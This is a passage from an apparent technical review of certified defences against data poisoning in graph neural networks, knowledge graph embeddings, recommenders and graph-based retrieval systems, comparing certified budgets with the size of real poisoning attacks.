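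In these figures, the attacker can choose different false labels for each prediction. Suppose one false label would change Sam's prediction and another would change Ann's. Neither prediction can be certified against an attacker with a budget of one, even though that attacker can't change both. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore calculated how many predictions are certain to stay the same when the attacker must use one set of false labels against all of them. With four false labels, more than 40% did for each of the GNNs they highlighted. This collective figure is useful for judging average reliability, but an investigator who cares about Sam's prediction needs its individual certificate.

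The proof is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For real networks it holds approximately and with high probability, provided the layers are wide enough. It also assumes that the attacker changes only labels. The search can take exponentially longer as the number of labelled nodes grows, because each one adds three yes-or-no variables. Sabanayagam and colleagues put the limit at graphs the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer. Gosch and colleagues put it at 100 to 200 training labels, far fewer than the 10,000 labelled accounts a bank might have.

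Voting did about as well as the exact method in a small test where both could run. On two classes of Cora-ML, the voting method ST-GPA had a certified accuracy of 67% with 5% of the labels false and 36% with 10% false, compared with 69% and 33% for the exact method. ST-GPA's result at 5% varied widely between runs. The two methods certify different models, so voting can have the higher certified accuracy even though the other method is exact.

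### Typed links and rankings

All these methods label nodes or graphs and treat every link as the same type. Voting could in principle extend to a knowledge graph, with a hash of the head, relation and tail deciding where each triple goes, but the parts would again contain too little data. An entity in FB15k-237 appears in 37 triples on average, or about 0.6 per part if there are 60 parts. In WN18RR, the average would be 0.07 per part. A KGE model can't learn a useful vector for an entity that appears in none of its training triples, and unlike the models trained on Cora-ML, it has no features to use instead.

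Ranking makes certification harder still. A fraud detector chooses between two labels, but link prediction on FB15k-237 chooses among 14,541 entities, so the votes may be split among many of them. If Joe gets 9 of 60 votes, Bob gets 6 and the rest go to other people, the certified budget is only 1. An investigator who reads the top ten needs a different guarantee, that Joe stays on the list. Proving this requires a bound on how far many rivals can rise at once.

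Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising*, do offer a certificate for link prediction, but it covers changes to an entity's vector instead of changes to the graph. They add random noise to the vector 1,000 times and count how often the model still gives the correct answer. If statistics show that the true rate is at least p, and p is above one half, the certified radius is

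radius = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If p is 0.84, for example, the radius is about σ, so shifting the vector by less than σ can't change the answer that the model usually gives under noise.

On FB15k-237, only 19% of test triples had a certificate of any size with TransE, and 21% with DistMult. The best result was 27%, from a model trained to cope with noise, but the same model reached 26% without that training. The radius also can't be converted into a number of triples, because retraining with a single false triple may move Sam's vector a long way and moves other vectors too.

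### Recommendations and answers to questions

One certificate for recommenders covers a more realistic threat, fake users. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains many recommenders on small random samples of users and recommends the items that most of the recommenders choose. If 60 of 6,060 users are fake, about 82% of samples of 20 users contain no fake users, compared with 37% of samples of 100. Smaller samples are therefore safer, but they give each recommender less to learn from.

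For a given number of fake users, PORE guarantees that at least r of the N items on a person's list will stay, however many items the fake users rate. This guarantee limits general damage better than promotion, because if it covers eight items out of ten, a seller could still get a product into one of the other two places. Jia and colleagues assume that the recommender learns only from ratings. If all the recommenders that vote on the list used the same item graph, one false fact could affect every vote, so the developer would have to divide the facts among them as well.

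A KG-RAG system could answer the question separately from each part of the graph and take a majority vote. But a two-step answer needs both of its triples in the same part, and with 60 parts the chance of this is 1 in 60. For most parts, the language model would have to answer from memory. The majority answer might be very stable, but it would reflect what the model had memorised instead of what the graph contains.

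For GraphRAG, dividing the documents before the language model extracts anything would make more sense, because each false document would then affect only one graph. But the operator would have to build and query 60 graphs. A fact stated in only one document, such as the minimum width of a stair, would also appear in only one graph and would probably be outvoted.

### Comparing certified budgets with real attacks

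A certified budget of 25 would be ample against the smallest attacks. Zhang and colleagues badly damaged many link predictions with a single deletion per target, but they attacked KGE models, which PGNNCert doesn't cover. The simulated fraud gangs added an average of 19 to 52 nodes, so even a unanimous vote among 50 models would protect against only some of these attacks. Tests of attacks on overall accuracy often alter a quarter of a graph's links, which on Cora-ML is about 2,000 links, five times the maximum ST-GPA can certify.

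Corrupting data from open sources can also be cheap. Sabanayagam and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Carlini and colleagues, who showed that they could have poisoned several widely used web-scale datasets for $60, although those datasets weren't graphs of accounts or payments. On a site with free registration, an attacker who can open 25 accounts can usually open 50, so a certificate for 25 new accounts gives little protection.

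The same certificate gives more protection if the operator makes accounts expensive to open. Suppose opening one requires identity papers, and a prediction is certified against 25 new accounts. An attacker who can't alter anything else would need at least 26 identities to change the prediction, even with full knowledge of the model. The operator can estimate what 26 identities would cost and compare that with what the attacker could gain.
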